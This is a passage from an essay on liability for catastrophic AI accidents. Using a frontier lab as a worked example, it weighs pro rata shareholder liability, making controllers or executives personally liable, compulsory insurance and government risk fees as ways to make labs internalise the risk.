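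In the running example, at least $8.5 trillion of the $10 trillion of harm goes unpaid. Divided across the lab's $1.5 trillion of shares, shareholders would owe about $5.67 for each dollar they held, on top of the dollar already lost. If victims recovered only the $250 billion that a company like Anthropic has in cash, shareholders would owe $6.50 per dollar.

Hansmann and Kraakman thought that even a catastrophic judgment was unlikely to exceed a public company's value by more than about five times, so this example is slightly worse than their worst case.

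| Shareholder | Value of lab shares before the accident | Extra bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person who bought shares directly | $1,000 | $5,667 |
| Venture partnership whose other startups have failed | $600 million | $3.4 billion |
| Founder with a stake like those at Anthropic | $20 billion | $113 billion |
| Index fund with 8% of the lab | $120 billion | $680 billion |
| Company with 14.5% of the lab, like Amazon's share of Anthropic | $218 billion | $1.23 trillion |

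The person with $1,000 of shares would lose $6,667 altogether, which is painful, but most people with reasonable savings could pay it. Small investors got at most $18.7 billion of stock in Anthropic's public offering. At the same rate, they would owe about $106 billion, or 1.2% of the $8.5 trillion, so a court could ignore them all and still collect nearly everything if the other shareholders paid.

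Suppose the index fund also owns 8% of every other listed company, and those companies are worth $100 trillion in total. Including its lab shares, the fund's holdings were worth $8.12 trillion before the catastrophe, so it could pay the $680 billion by selling some of its other shares. The payment and the loss of the lab shares' value would together reduce the fund's value by just under 10%. A saver with $10,000 in the fund would lose about $985 but would not be billed directly.

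If a fund could not pay, Hansmann and Kraakman would make its members pay the remaining debt. Otherwise, investors could put their lab shares into a fund that owned nothing else, and victims might find that it had no assets left to pay them. A saver with $1,000 in such a fund would owe the same $5,667 as someone who had bought the shares directly. For ordinary pension funds, which are usually diversified enough to pay, they suggest making only the fund liable. Otherwise, retired people might get bills for investments they never chose.

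The venture partnership from the earlier example, which backed 20 startups, is in more trouble because its only remaining asset is now worthless. Hansmann and Kraakman would extend liability to limited partners too, so a pension fund with a tenth of the partnership would owe $340 million, or 0.7% of its assets if it has $50 billion. It is less clear what the partnership's managers should owe. They expected a fifth of the profits but put in little of the money, so dividing liability in proportion to money invested would still leave them with a much larger share of the gains than of the losses.

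If a company like Amazon could not pay the $1.23 trillion, its own shareholders would owe the rest under the same principle, and the index fund would get a second bill through its Amazon shares.

### How much would courts have to collect?

If shareholders expected to pay the full $10 trillion, they would spend up to $10 billion a year, instead of $1.5 billion, to remove the 0.1% yearly risk of the accident. They would therefore accept the $5 billion precaution. Because they already stand to lose $1.5 trillion, they would accept it even if they expected courts to collect only another $3.5 trillion, or 41% of the excess damages. Under double liability, receivers of failed national banks collected about half of what they billed shareholders, though the sums were vastly smaller.

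Full collection would also make diversification matter much less. Under limited liability, a universal owner would pay up to $6.5 billion a year for the precaution, while an investor who owns only the lab would pay up to $1.5 billion. If the lab's shareholders compensated all the victims, including the other companies the universal owner holds, the universal owner would lose money only as a shareholder of the lab. Both investors would then want the lab to spend up to $10 billion a year, which is what the precaution is worth to society.

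In practice, the two would still differ. Courts generally award nothing for purely financial losses, so a universal owner would still bear some of the harm to other companies. Someone whose whole fortune is in the lab cannot lose more than that fortune, however large the damages.

### Moving the shares out of reach

*The Limited Future of Unlimited Liability* (Grundfest 1992) argues that the stock market would defeat the rule by moving shares in dangerous companies to people whom courts could not force to pay. In the running example, the extra liability lowers the value of an Anthropic share by about $6.70 for anyone who expects to pay it. A buyer who could avoid paying would still value the share at $83, and so could outbid everyone else.

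The original investors could get much of the same return without owning the shares. A bank in a country that does not enforce American judgments could buy the shares and sign a derivative contract with an American investor. The bank would pay the investor any gain in the share price, and the investor would pay the bank any loss. According to Carney, Grundfest expected mutual funds to set themselves up offshore and use derivatives in this way.

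Hansmann and Kraakman (1992), in *Do the Capital Markets Compel Limited Liability*, count four escape routes in Grundfest's argument and answer each of them.

A company could try to avoid shareholder liability by issuing very few ordinary shares and raising most of its money through bonds that convert into shares. Courts could treat the bonds as shares if the company had issued them for that purpose. This would matter at Anthropic, where Amazon holds convertible notes as well as shares. Amazon might have good commercial reasons for the notes, so a court would have to decide how much of its lending was really ownership.

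A bank could also create a fund that held only one dangerous company's shares and sold investors nothing but debt and options. Hansmann and Kraakman think any court would recognize that the fund existed only to avoid liability and would divide that liability among its investors.

The third route is to spread the shares among people who each owe too little to be worth suing. LoPucki warns that a pro rata rule would require thousands of lawsuits. The law professor David Leebron thought that for public companies with many small shareholders, the cost of collection might make the rule pointless. Hansmann and Kraakman would have Congress create a single collection procedure, with shareholders who wrongly refused to pay also owing the cost of pursuing them. Trustees in ordinary bankruptcies already collect from thousands of people who owe a company money.

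Foreign shareholders are the hardest to reach, as Hansmann and Kraakman admit. They suggest requiring that at least 60% of a company's shares in dangerous industries belong to investors whom American courts can reach. These could be US residents, institutions with substantial American assets, or investors from countries that have agreed by treaty to accept the judgments. A company could avoid this requirement by buying a very large amount of insurance. Another version would make the reachable shareholders pay the unreachable shareholders' portion as well. If they held 60% of the lab in the example, they would owe $9.44 per dollar instead of $5.67, and the company could pay them higher dividends in return.

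These answers deal well with crude evasion. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that American companies can deduct interest but not dividends from their taxable profits, yet most have not replaced all their shares with debt. The derivative contracts are harder to deal with, because investors use them for many honest reasons. Hansmann and Kraakman would leave them alone and rely on the 60% rule to keep enough shares within reach.

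People were already looking for ways around liability at the time. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill, one international oil company put some of its oil, while at sea, in the name of a Swiss company controlled by the fugitive trader Marc Rich. Hansmann and Kraakman also cite a Texan who offered to own refiners' oil during the voyage for at least 20 cents a barrel, and planned to move to Switzerland with his family so that American courts could not reach his money. They doubt that many people have the wealth, skill and nerve to own whole companies on these terms. That is a good answer for a chemical plant, which needs an owner who can run it, but a listed AI lab can keep its managers while millions of its shares move abroad.

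### Which court could send the bill?

Alexander (1992), in *Unlimited Shareholder Liability Through a Procedural Lens*, argued that an American state could not impose the rule by itself, because shareholders' liability depends on the law of the state where the company is incorporated. She also argued that it would be unconstitutional for a state's courts to make passive shareholders elsewhere pay if they had no real connection with that state.

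In *A Procedural Focus on Unlimited Shareholder Liability*, Hansmann and Kraakman (1992) imagine a chemical company incorporated in Delaware. A gas leak at its plant in Illinois kills 2,000 people and injures 8,000. The damages are $10 billion, but the subsidiary that runs the plant has only $20 million, and its parent has $5 billion. Illinois has adopted pro rata liability, but Delaware has not. If Delaware law applies, the victims get only the $20 million. If Illinois law applies, they also get the parent's $5 billion and can claim nearly $5 billion more from its shareholders.

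If Delaware law decided whether shareholders were liable, the state could attract companies by protecting them from victims who live elsewhere. Hansmann and Kraakman therefore think the law of the place where people were hurt should apply, as it usually does in other tort cases. If that place were Illinois, shareholders would not have to travel there to defend themselves, because the company would already have argued the case for them. They could dispute only details such as how many shares they had owned.

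The Supreme Court gave this view some support in *Pinney v. Nelson* (1901) and *Thomas v. Matthiessen* (1914), which let California apply its own pro rata rule to out-of-state shareholders of companies incorporated elsewhere. In *Thomas*, the Arizona company's charter said that shareholders would not be personally liable, but the Court held that this did not protect a shareholder who had agreed that the company would do business in California. Alexander replied that the shareholders in these cases could be understood to have accepted California law, which is harder to say of someone who buys a few shares through a phone app.

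The two sides disagree less about what Congress could do. Alexander described a federal law that could make pro rata liability work, and Hansmann and Kraakman agree that a federal law would be better than leaving the matter to the states. It would also suit an AI accident, which could injure people in all fifty states at once. But no American law can force a foreign court to collect what shareholders owe.

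### California and American Express

From 1849 until 1931, California made shareholders liable pro rata for their companies' ordinary business debts as well as torts. The state grew enormously in those years, so the rule did not prevent companies from raising money. California might have grown faster without it, but Schley observed that share prices there did not rise when the state ended the rule.

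A more recent example is American Express, whose shareholders were liable pro rata until it became a limited liability corporation in 1965. Carney describes a study by the economist Peter Grossman, who found that the company had as many as 25,000 shareholders and that its shares traded normally. Only one shareholder owned as much as 10%. This is good evidence that a modern stock market can handle shares that carry pro rata liability.

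The American Express example is much weaker evidence about catastrophic risk, because the company mostly sold traveler's checks and credit cards, which were unlikely to injure anyone. In 1963 it faced claims for more than twice its net assets after certifying stocks of soybean oil, but investors may not have foreseen this. Carney adds that nobody knows how much the affair influenced the company's decision to adopt limited liability two years later.

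Even joint and several liability did not stop people from investing. By 1844, England had almost 1,000 joint stock companies, some with thousands of shareholders, and each shareholder could be liable for all of the company's debts. The evidence from Scotland is mixed, however. In the early nineteenth century, its limited liability banks were on average ten times as large as its unlimited ones, but the unlimited banks together held most of the country's banking assets.

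These cases show that investors will buy shares with unlimited liability when large bills seem unlikely. None of them tested whether courts could collect trillions of dollars, or whether the threat of such a bill made a company safer.

### What it would cost a frontier lab to raise money

Pro rata liability doesn't have to make capital much more expensive for a lab that can cheaply reduce its risk. If Anthropic did nothing about the 0.1% yearly risk, its share price would fall by about $6.70. If it bought the $5 billion precaution instead, the price would fall by only about $2.76, because the precaution would also remove the $1.5 billion a year that shareholders already expect to lose. With that smaller drop, Anthropic's November share sale would have raised about $3.9 billion less, out of nearly $118 billion.

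The main difficulty is that nobody knows how likely a catastrophe is. If investors came to believe the risk was 1% a year and that nothing could reduce it, the extra liability would cut the share price by well over half. The lab should struggle to raise money if that belief were right, but a mistaken guess could deprive a useful company of funding. Limited liability protects labs from investors' fears of catastrophe, whether or not those fears are justified.

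A smaller or privately held lab might suffer more than Anthropic. Its venture investors would have to explain to pension funds why a $10 million investment could lead to a much larger bill. Some would probably lend to the lab instead of buying its shares, or insist on insurance that the lab could not get.

### Foreign labs and state investors

A lab could not escape liability simply by incorporating in another country. Under Hansmann and Kraakman's approach, American law would still govern claims by people it hurt in the United States, and the government could require a foreign company to post a bond or carry very large insurance before doing business there. They would also let companies carry such insurance as an alternative to the 60% rule. Anthropic has warned that insurers could not cover a catastrophe. If so, a frontier lab could hardly use that alternative.

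A foreign lab whose shareholders did not expect to pay damages could still gain an advantage by raising money on better terms and spending less on safety. Hansmann and Kraakman argue that if other countries want to subsidize their industries by letting them harm local workers and rivers, America should not copy them. Their argument is weaker for AI, because a model built abroad could help someone attack Americans. If strict rules in the United States moved development to a less careful lab, Americans could be in more danger.

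Liability could also be hard to enforce against state investment funds. Singapore's GIC has invested in Anthropic, and at $5.67 of liability per dollar of shares, a state fund with $10 billion of shares in the lab would owe $57 billion. Such funds often have large American holdings that a court might try to seize, but American law partly protects foreign governments' property. A treaty could settle the matter in advance. Few governments would be eager to sign one that could cost them tens of billions of dollars for a lab's mistake, although the United States could make signing a condition of investing in a lab.

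### When the bill is larger than the shareholders' wealth

Anthropic's seven founders own about 13% of the company, based on its basic share count. In the example, holders of a stake that size would owe over $1 trillion but could pay only a tiny part of it, since most of their wealth would have disappeared with the lab. Under the pro rata rule, nobody else would have to cover the rest.

Courts would therefore have to collect from the other owners to reach the 41% that makes the $5 billion precaution worthwhile. Amazon and Google together own about 28% of Anthropic. If they held the same stakes in the example lab, they would together owe nearly $2.4 trillion. Both are worth trillions of dollars, but that value, like Anthropic's, is the price of their shares, not cash. To pay, they would have to borrow or sell new shares, and investors would have just seen how much owning part of a lab could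 cost them.

Diversified funds could pay more easily, but they would all have to sell shares at once. Their sales would push down share prices for everyone, including people who had never owned any part of the lab, and the funds would raise less money as prices fell. Courts could reduce the damage by spreading payments over many years, but victims would then wait longer, and a future government would have more time to cancel the debt.

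Shareholders could cover a less extreme accident far more easily. If the $1.5 trillion lab caused $3 trillion of harm, its shareholders would owe one more dollar for each dollar invested. An index fund could pay that fairly easily, and even a large corporate shareholder might manage it. The pro rata rule is most convincing for accidents of about this size, which are too large for the lab to pay for but small enough for its owners to cover.

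Hansmann and Kraakman were unsure whether their rule would be worth adopting. "Maybe such a regime would not be worth the candle," they wrote in 1992. "Maybe it would." At a frontier lab, the rule's value would depend largely on which shareholders it threatened. It would greatly increase what Amazon, Google and the index funds could lose, but they have little say over which models Anthropic releases. It would add almost nothing to the possible losses of a founder whose fortune is already in the company. Mendelson (2002), in *A Control-Based Approach to Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, argues that a pro rata share of liability is too small a threat for controlling shareholders, because they can get more than their share of the company's benefits.

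## Should controllers, parent companies or executives pay instead?

Making controllers pay would work best where one rich company owns an AI lab outright, because the parent can decide how careful the lab is and has other businesses it could lose. At Anthropic and OpenAI, whoever controls the lab has little wealth outside it, while the cloud companies that could pay large damages have few formal powers over the labs. The main proposals would extend liability to whoever actually controls a company, any shareholder with the power to control it, or its highest-ranking officers.

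### What courts can do now

Courts sometimes pierce the corporate veil and make a company's owners pay. *Piercing the Corporate Veil* (Thompson, 1991) found that courts did so in about 40% of 1,583 reported American decisions. A typical victim's chances may be very different, since most disputes settle or never reach a reported decision. Courts pierced the veil less often in tort cases than in contract cases, and less often when the shareholder was another company than when it was a person. They did not pierce it in any of the nine cases involving publicly held companies.

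Nine cases is a small sample, but Anthropic's shareholders probably have little to fear from veil piercing, because courts mostly look for misuse of the company. In *Do Courts Get It Right When Piercing The Corporate Veil?*, Gevurtz (2025) examined more than 300 decisions that went against the owners. In about three-quarters, the court could reasonably have found that the owners had deceived creditors or improperly taken money out of the company. In *Humans, Machines, and the Corporate Veil* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026), Douglas Barnard and Peter Oh find that judges also care whether the company had enough capital and followed corporate formalities. But according to LoPucki, too little capital is not enough by itself to justify piercing. A court would have little reason to pierce the veil of a lab that was honest with its creditors and kept its money in the business, even if the lab recklessly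 risked strangers' lives.

Millon (2007), in *Piercing the Corporate Veil, Financial Responsibility, and the Limits of Limited Liability*, proposes that courts hold controlling shareholders personally liable if they failed to provide a reasonable amount of insurance or cash for the injuries their company was likely to cause. Shareholders who had provided it would owe nothing more, even if the damages were larger. No insurer could cover a $10 trillion accident, so a court would have to decide how much cash was reasonable for a frontier lab. If it decided that $250 billion was enough, Anthropic's controllers would keep their limited liability.

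Managers are generally liable only for torts they took part in. An executive who personally approved a release despite clear evidence of danger could therefore be liable, but one whose subordinates hid the evidence probably would not be. The law is stricter when the victims are investors. Mendelson points out that people who control a company can be liable for its violations of securities law. Anthropic's founders might therefore be personally liable if the prospectus misled buyers of its shares, but controlling the lab would not by itself make them liable to strangers it injured.

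### When a court could reach a cloud company

To make a cloud company pay for a lab's torts, victims would have to show that the company itself had done something wrong, not just that it had financed, supplied or partly owned the lab.

Victims of Dow Corning, which made silicone breast implants, tried this. Dow Chemical and Corning each owned half of the company, and their current and former officers and directors filled its board. Dow Corning filed for bankruptcy in 1995, facing a flood of lawsuits, and Mendelson reports that courts refused to pierce the veil. But Dow Chemical had researched the safety of silicone for decades, and Nevada's highest court held it directly liable for doing that work negligently. California's highest court rejected the same theory. (Critics have also questioned the scientific evidence behind the implant claims.)

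Amazon, Google or Microsoft could face a similar claim if it took on safety testing for a lab and did it badly. The risk of such a claim gives cloud companies a reason not to test at all.

It could also become liable by taking over the lab's daily decisions. *Beyond "Unlimiting" Shareholder Liability* (Glynn, 2004) gives the example of Cargill, a lender that essentially took over the operations of a company that owed it money. Similarly, under *Bestfoods*, a parent that runs a polluting plant itself must help pay for the cleanup. A right to withhold a payment until a lab installs more chips gives far less control than that.

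Victims might have an easier case against a cloud company that sold the model to them or their attacker. From January through September 2026, Anthropic earned about 44% of its revenue by selling through the cloud companies' marketplaces, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). In many states, a business that sells a defective product can be liable along with the product's maker. But courts haven't settled whether an AI model counts as a product, and a claim against the cloud company wouldn't help if criminals had stolen the model or bought access directly from the lab.

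### LoPucki's controller liability statute

LoPucki proposes a federal statute that would make the people and companies who control a business liable for its torts. Passive shareholders would keep limited liability, so index funds and small investors could still diversify safely. LoPucki names AI among the technologies that could cause ever-larger disasters. LoPucki also expects the companies that deploy these technologies to have few assets by design, though that describes a small startup better than it describes Anthropic.

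The statute would apply to whoever actually controlled the company, through shares or by other means. Someone who had the power to control it but never used that power would not be liable.

Liability would fall on whoever controlled the lab at the time of the wrongful act, even if the harm came later. Suppose a lab negligently releases a model in March, its controller sells out in May, and criminals use the model to spread a disease in June. The seller, not the buyer, would owe the damages, so a controller could not avoid liability by selling before the harm occurred. The date of the wrongful act would be harder to fix if the lab had trained the model carelessly under one controller and let thieves copy it under another, though a court hearing a negligence claim has to identify the careless decision anyway.

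Victims could usually sue the company and its controller in a single lawsuit, instead of the thousands that a pro rata rule might require. A disaster with a million victims would still produce a huge number of claims, but all against the same few defendants.

Grundfest objected that pro rata liability would move shares to owners whom American courts could not reach. LoPucki answers this by proposing that controllers anywhere in the world be required to submit to American courts before their companies could do business in the United States. Controllers who didn't pay a judgment could no longer do business there, and the government would impose diplomatic sanctions on countries that shielded them.

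The threat of losing its American business gives a foreign owner a reason to pay a judgment only if the business is worth more than the judgment. An owner with a $50 billion business in the United States would pay a $10 billion judgment to keep it, but would probably abandon it rather than pay $1 trillion. The threat would also have little effect on a foreign lab that gave its models away online and had no American business to lose.

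### The power to control

Under Mendelson's earlier proposal, a shareholder able to control a company would be liable even if it stayed passive. A majority shareholder would always qualify. For smaller stakes, a court would decide based on the facts, perhaps starting from rules of thumb in other areas of law. The American Law Institute, a body of legal experts, presumes control above 25% of the votes, and the Securities and Exchange Commission has cited a widely held belief that 20% is usually enough in a company with many shareholders. A pension fund whose 8% stake once decided a director's election would not be liable. Shareholders who controlled a company together would each owe victims the full sum, and could then recover part of it from one another.

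LoPucki's test imposes liability only for actual control, which gives large investors an incentive never to ask about safety. Under Mendelson's test, a majority shareholder could not escape liability that way.

However, her rule covers only control that comes from owning shares. Glynn expects sophisticated investors to replace some of their shares with loans and contracts that give them similar influence. LoPucki's statute could reach these investors only if a court decided that their influence amounted to control. Glynn doubts that courts could decide this consistently, and cites LoPucki's earlier argument that a business has "no sharp boundaries."

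Delaware's judges have had the same difficulty in disputes among shareholders. *How To Evaluate Non-Majority Control* (Laster, 2026) describes two groups of decisions. One group applied formal tests and often dismissed claims against minority shareholders early, while the other weighed every source of influence. Delaware's legislature has since adopted a formal definition of a controlling stockholder. A liability law that copied a definition based on votes would not cover Amazon and Google, because their Anthropic shares generally carry no votes.

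### The person in charge

Glynn would make a company's highest-ranking officers liable rather than its shareholders. The chief executive would be liable for all of the company's torts, and an officer with final authority over one part of the business would be liable for torts in that part. Anyone else who ran the company day to day would also be liable, so the owners could not avoid liability by appointing a figurehead. Glynn thinks courts could adopt this rule without new legislation by extending the principle that employers are liable for their employees' torts.

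Glynn thinks executives would rarely have to pay, because they would demand protection before taking the job. They could insist that the company hold enough capital, buy insurance and promise to cover their losses. At a frontier lab, these protections would fail in the disasters that matter most, because the lab would be bankrupt and no insurance would be large enough. A chief executive could ask Amazon or Google to guarantee the rest, but neither would be likely to sign an unlimited guarantee.

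### Who would be liable at three kinds of lab

The table applies the three rules to Anthropic, OpenAI (in which Microsoft has a large minority stake), and a lab that is a subsidiary of a technology group.

| Lab | Mendelson: power to control through shares | LoPucki: actual control | Glynn: highest officers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic | The founders, and perhaps the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The founders | The chief executive |
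| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, and less probably Microsoft | The foundation, and Microsoft if it directed the lab | The chief executive |
| Subsidiary of a technology group | The parent, and any founder with most of its votes | The parent, and any founder who directs it | The subsidiary's chief executive, and anyone at the parent who ran it day to day |

Anthropic's founders hold their controlling vote through a limited liability company, whose single Class F share has no economic rights, according to Anthropic's prospectus. If the founders' company owned nothing else, a judgment against it would be worthless. A useful rule would have to make the seven people behind the company liable, as LoPucki's would.

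The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a harder case, because it elects most of Anthropic's directors but has no financial stake in the company. If its trustees were personally liable for trillions of dollars, they would have good reason to resign. LoPucki's statute might not cover them, since it applies to beneficial owners. But a general exemption for controllers with no financial interest would encourage other companies to give formal control to friendly trustees.

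At OpenAI, the foundation is the obvious controller, but its stake would be worth little after a catastrophe. Microsoft held roughly 27% after the 2025 reorganization, just above the American Law Institute's threshold for presuming control, though a court would have to consider that the foundation chooses the whole board. Microsoft gained real influence in 2023 by offering jobs to Sam Altman and his colleagues, but that influence didn't come from votes, and Microsoft used it to intervene once in a crisis, not to run the company.

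The technology group is much simpler. Controller liability would stop the parent from protecting its other assets by moving its models into a subsidiary.

### How much would they have to lose?

Liability can change a controller's decision only if the controller has something left to lose. Suppose a controller of the $1.5 trillion lab in the running example has lab shares worth *V* and other wealth of *W*, and would lose both in the $10 trillion accident. If only money matters to the controller, it will want the lab to spend up to

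$1.5 billion × (1 + *W*/*V*)

a year to remove the risk. The ratio matters because the controller bears only part of the lab's safety bill but risks all of its own other wealth.

The wealth figures in the table are invented. Each of the two companies is worth $4 trillion, including its part of the lab.

| Who is liable | Lab shares (*V*) | Other wealth (*W*) | Would want the lab to spend up to, per year | Most it could pay of the $8.5 trillion in excess damages |
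| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Founder | $20 billion | $0.2 billion | $1.52 billion | 0.002% |
| Founder who has given away 80% of the shares | $4 billion | $0.2 billion | $1.58 billion | 0.002% |
| Parent that owns the whole lab | $1.5 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $4 billion | 29% |
| Cloud company with 27% of the lab | $405 billion | $3.6 trillion | $14.8 billion | 42% |
| Chief executive with no shares | None | $0.1 billion | No limit | 0.001% |

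Anthropic's seven founders would reject the $5 billion precaution even if they were personally liable. If they had all given away 80% of their shares, as they have pledged, and sold the rest at the offer price before the accident, they could together pay about $28 billion, or 0.3% of the excess damages. They could also keep control while owning very little of the company. Lichtenberg notes that the founders' share would preserve their say even if they gave away 98% of their stock.

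The formula probably understates how much founders would fear personal liability, because a founder who loses $20 billion is still rich if they keep another $200 million, but ruined if they lose that too. The New England bankers with more of their household's wealth at risk did make safer loans, though fear of ruin would not increase the money available to compensate victims.

The parent company also rejects the $5 billion precaution, since it would spend at most $4 billion a year. It would spend only up to $1.5 billion if limited liability protected it from its subsidiary's debts. A parent worth more than $5 trillion would buy the precaution. Akey and Appel found that chemical plants polluted more once their parents had gained protection, which suggests that parents respond to liability for their subsidiaries' debts.

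The cloud company could pay the most, though its market value is not cash and would fall sharply if it were held liable. It would want to spend more than the $10 billion a year that the precaution is worth to society, because the lab's other shareholders would pay 73% of the cost. But it is also the investor that all three rules are most likely to miss.

### Would controllers become too careful, or step back?

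A chief executive who was personally liable but owned no shares would want any precaution that reduced the risk of personal ruin, even one that cost the lab $50 billion a year. Hansmann and Kraakman thought that uninsured managers would spend too much on safety or, more likely, resign. Glynn replies that share-based pay, shareholder pressure and the stock market would restrain such spending.

Shares would help, but the amount matters. Under the formula, an executive with $100 million in other wealth and about $18 million in lab shares would want to spend exactly $10 billion a year to remove the risk, which is what removing it is worth to society. With $43 million in shares, the same executive would only just accept the $5 billion precaution. Executives at successful labs tend to own far more than that, so excessive caution is more likely in a newly hired manager than in a founder.

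Founders could respond by giving up formal control. Anthropic's founders could surrender the Class F share, which pays them nothing, and keep running the company as executives. They might then escape Mendelson's rule, which does not cover a chief executive who merely holds a small stake. Glynn's rule would still apply to the chief executive, and LoPucki's might apply to the founders if they still controlled the company in practice. Outside shareholders would gain the power to elect three directors, but most of them would still owe nothing after an accident.

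Glynn fears that pension funds would cut their holdings or stop questioning managers to avoid looking like controllers. Mendelson's rule is meant to spare small minority holders, but a fund with 10% of a smaller lab could not be sure whether a court would treat it as a controller. If a company had no controlling shareholder, her rule would give victims nobody to sue besides the company.

On the other hand, Bebchuk and Kastiel (2026) argue in *Controllers Unbound* that Delaware's recent loosening of the rules will increase the number of public companies with controllers and let controllers take more private benefits from them. This strengthens Mendelson's point that a controller can gain more from a company's risks than its shareholding suggests.

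### Calls for personal liability in 2026

The idea has some support among AI investors. In *No one is personally accountable for AI. This must change*, Tsetis (2026), who has invested in Anthropic and xAI, calls for legal consequences for AI executives who knowingly release dangerous systems, ignore their safety teams or hide problems from regulators. When he ran a company that sold hair-growth supplements, fear of personal liability made him look for dangers that were not on any checklist. This is one executive's experience, in an industry where a bad product mainly harms the people who choose to buy it.

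Tsetis's proposal is narrower than Glynn's because he would not punish executives for every failure. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Corporate executives should have more personal liability for a company’s actions* also favors a narrow change, in which Canadian courts would create an exception to limited liability for controllers. It compares the exception to the strict liability of people who keep dangerous animals.

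A more extreme idea, from an internet forum post, is the "unlimited liability corporation." After a company did something terrible, legislators could pass a law giving it this status, and victims could then take everything its executives owned. In the United States, such a law would probably be a bill of attainder, an act that punishes particular people without a trial, which the Constitution forbids. LoPucki's statute would avoid this problem because it would apply to all companies and courts would decide each case.

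Tsetis leaves open whether the penalties should be civil or criminal, but the choice matters for founders, because damages would add little to what they already stand to lose with the lab, whereas prison would be a serious threat. But prosecutors would have to prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt, and a conviction would do almost nothing to pay the victims' $8.5 trillion.

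## Can incentives be corrected while limited liability stays?

A government could correct shareholders' incentives without ending limited liability by charging a lab for its risks before anyone gets hurt, but the right charge is hard to set. In the running example, a 0.1% annual chance of a $10 trillion accident costs society $10 billion a year. Shareholders bear only $1.5 billion of that, so they refuse a $5 billion precaution. A remedy that made the precaution worth another $3.5 billion a year to them would change their decision, and one that added $8.5 billion would make them take the whole harm into account.

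The charge also has to fall when the lab becomes safer. If Congress taxed every frontier lab $8.5 billion a year regardless of how safe it was, shareholders would pay for the risk but still refuse the precaution, because taking it would not reduce their tax. Their incentive to remove the risk therefore depends on how much they would save by doing so, not on how much they pay.

### Minimum assets and compulsory insurance

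A government could require frontier labs to hold enough assets to pay for an accident. A minimum of $5 trillion, the point at which shareholders start to buy the precaution, would work in principle, but the owners of the $1.5 trillion lab would have to add $3.5 trillion, which hardly anyone could raise. Simkovic, citing a 2005 paper by Shavell, warns that minimum asset rules can keep useful companies out of a market and reduce competition. He finds this less troubling if the rule covers only activities known to be very risky. That is a fair defense of a $50 billion minimum, which would prevent a company from training a frontier model when it has almost nothing to lose, but a $5 trillion minimum would probably close the industry.

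Insurance needs less money in advance, because the insurer promises to pay later in return for a yearly premium. The fair premium to cover the lab's $8.5 trillion of excess damages would be $8.5 billion a year, falling to zero once the lab bought the precaution. Shareholders would then save the full $10 billion a year. But insurers have nowhere near the capacity to cover that much, as Anthropic told its investors. If they could offer $500 billion of cover, removing the risk would save shareholders $2 billion a year, including $0.5 billion in premiums.

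Insurance can also make a lab less careful, which economists call moral hazard. A lab with a $500 billion policy would lose little of its own money in a $300 billion accident. Simkovic explains that compulsory insurance works well when insurers can see how careful each customer is and set premiums accordingly. If they can't, the insurance weakens the customer's incentive to take precautions.

The insurer may not be able to pay either. Simkovic notes that compulsory insurance moves the judgment-proof problem from the company to its insurer, and that the insurer AIG needed federal support in 2008 after taking on too much mortgage risk. Suppose an insurer with $100 billion promised to pay up to $8.5 trillion. It could lose only its $100 billion, so its expected loss would be $100 million a year. It could sell the policy for $200 million and profit on average, and the lab would meet the legal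 requirement with little added reason to be careful.

According to Trout, insurance reduces harm overall only if insurers' efforts to prevent harm outweigh the moral hazard that coverage creates. Insurers can inspect their customers, turn away careless ones, pay for safety research and lobby for stricter rules. But those competing for business may set premiums too low or accept safety measures that exist only on paper. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though it did not fund his research.

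He therefore favors a narrow mandate that would require a few large developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. They would all use one specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers own. He would not let a lab satisfy the mandate with a pure captive, an insurer that the lab owns and that covers only the lab, because the lab would be insuring itself with its own money.

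Nobody has the accident records needed to set the premium. Trout responds to this problem by drawing on case studies of how insurers have priced nuclear accidents, terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks. A specialized insurer might well learn to tell a careful lab from a careless one, as the companies that sold bonds to Texas drillers seem to have done. But even an insurer with perfect judgment would need trillions of dollars to cover the accident in the example.

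### Fees for government insurance

If private insurers cannot cover the worst accidents, the government could do so and charge for it. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory program in which developers would pay a fee for each training run that uses more than a certain amount of computing, and the government would cover harms that nobody else could insure. Trout points out that governments tend to rescue important industries and help disaster victims anyway, so taxpayers already carry much of this risk without being paid for it.

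The fee should depend on how dangerous the run is. The American indemnity program for nuclear power plants charged a fixed amount per unit of a plant's maximum power output, so an operator who made a plant safer without making it smaller paid the same fee.

Trout would estimate AI risks by regularly surveying experts, including people at the labs. Each expert would estimate, for example, how likely a model of a given size is to cause a certain disaster within a year, and predict how the other experts will answer. Under a scoring method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, experts earn the most for answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted. Experts who believe most of the others are honest can expect to earn the most by being honest too. A lab would still want to understate its own risk, so the government could leave out that lab's answers when calculating the lab's fee.

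Part of the money would pay for safety research. Trout suggests a matching formula that favors research several labs find useful. A project's total funding would be the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. If four labs each gave $1 million, the project would get $16 million, with the government adding $12 million. If one lab gave $4 million by itself, the government would add nothing.

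In the example, a correct fee would be $8.5 billion a year, assuming one large training run a year. With that fee, removing the risk would save shareholders the full $10 billion. The company would pay the fee, so shareholders in Switzerland would bear their part of it without a court having to find them. This is an important advantage over pro rata liability, which depends on collecting from shareholders after the accident.

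The weak point is that the experts surveyed may all be wrong, even though the scoring method gives them a reason to report what they believe. If they put the risk at 0.01% instead of 0.1%, the fee would be $0.85 billion. Even shareholders who knew the true risk would then save only $2.35 billion a year by removing it, and would reject the precaution. Trout replies that a government agency working alone would know even less, and that a survey lets labs reveal what they know about the danger without disclosing their technical secrets.

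The survey would also have to distinguish between labs. Trout recommends a fee based on the amount of computing, adjusted for how efficiently the developer uses it. The program would repeat the mistake of the nuclear fees unless it also charged less to labs with better safeguards. Otherwise, labs could lower their fees only by training smaller models.

Unlike later payments, a fee charged in advance can account for the risk of extinction. Even a one-in-a-million yearly chance of that $8,000 trillion loss would justify a fee of $8 billion a year. As Trout acknowledges, the government could not compensate anyone after extinction, but the fee would still give the lab a reason to lower the risk.

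### Sending the bill to Delaware

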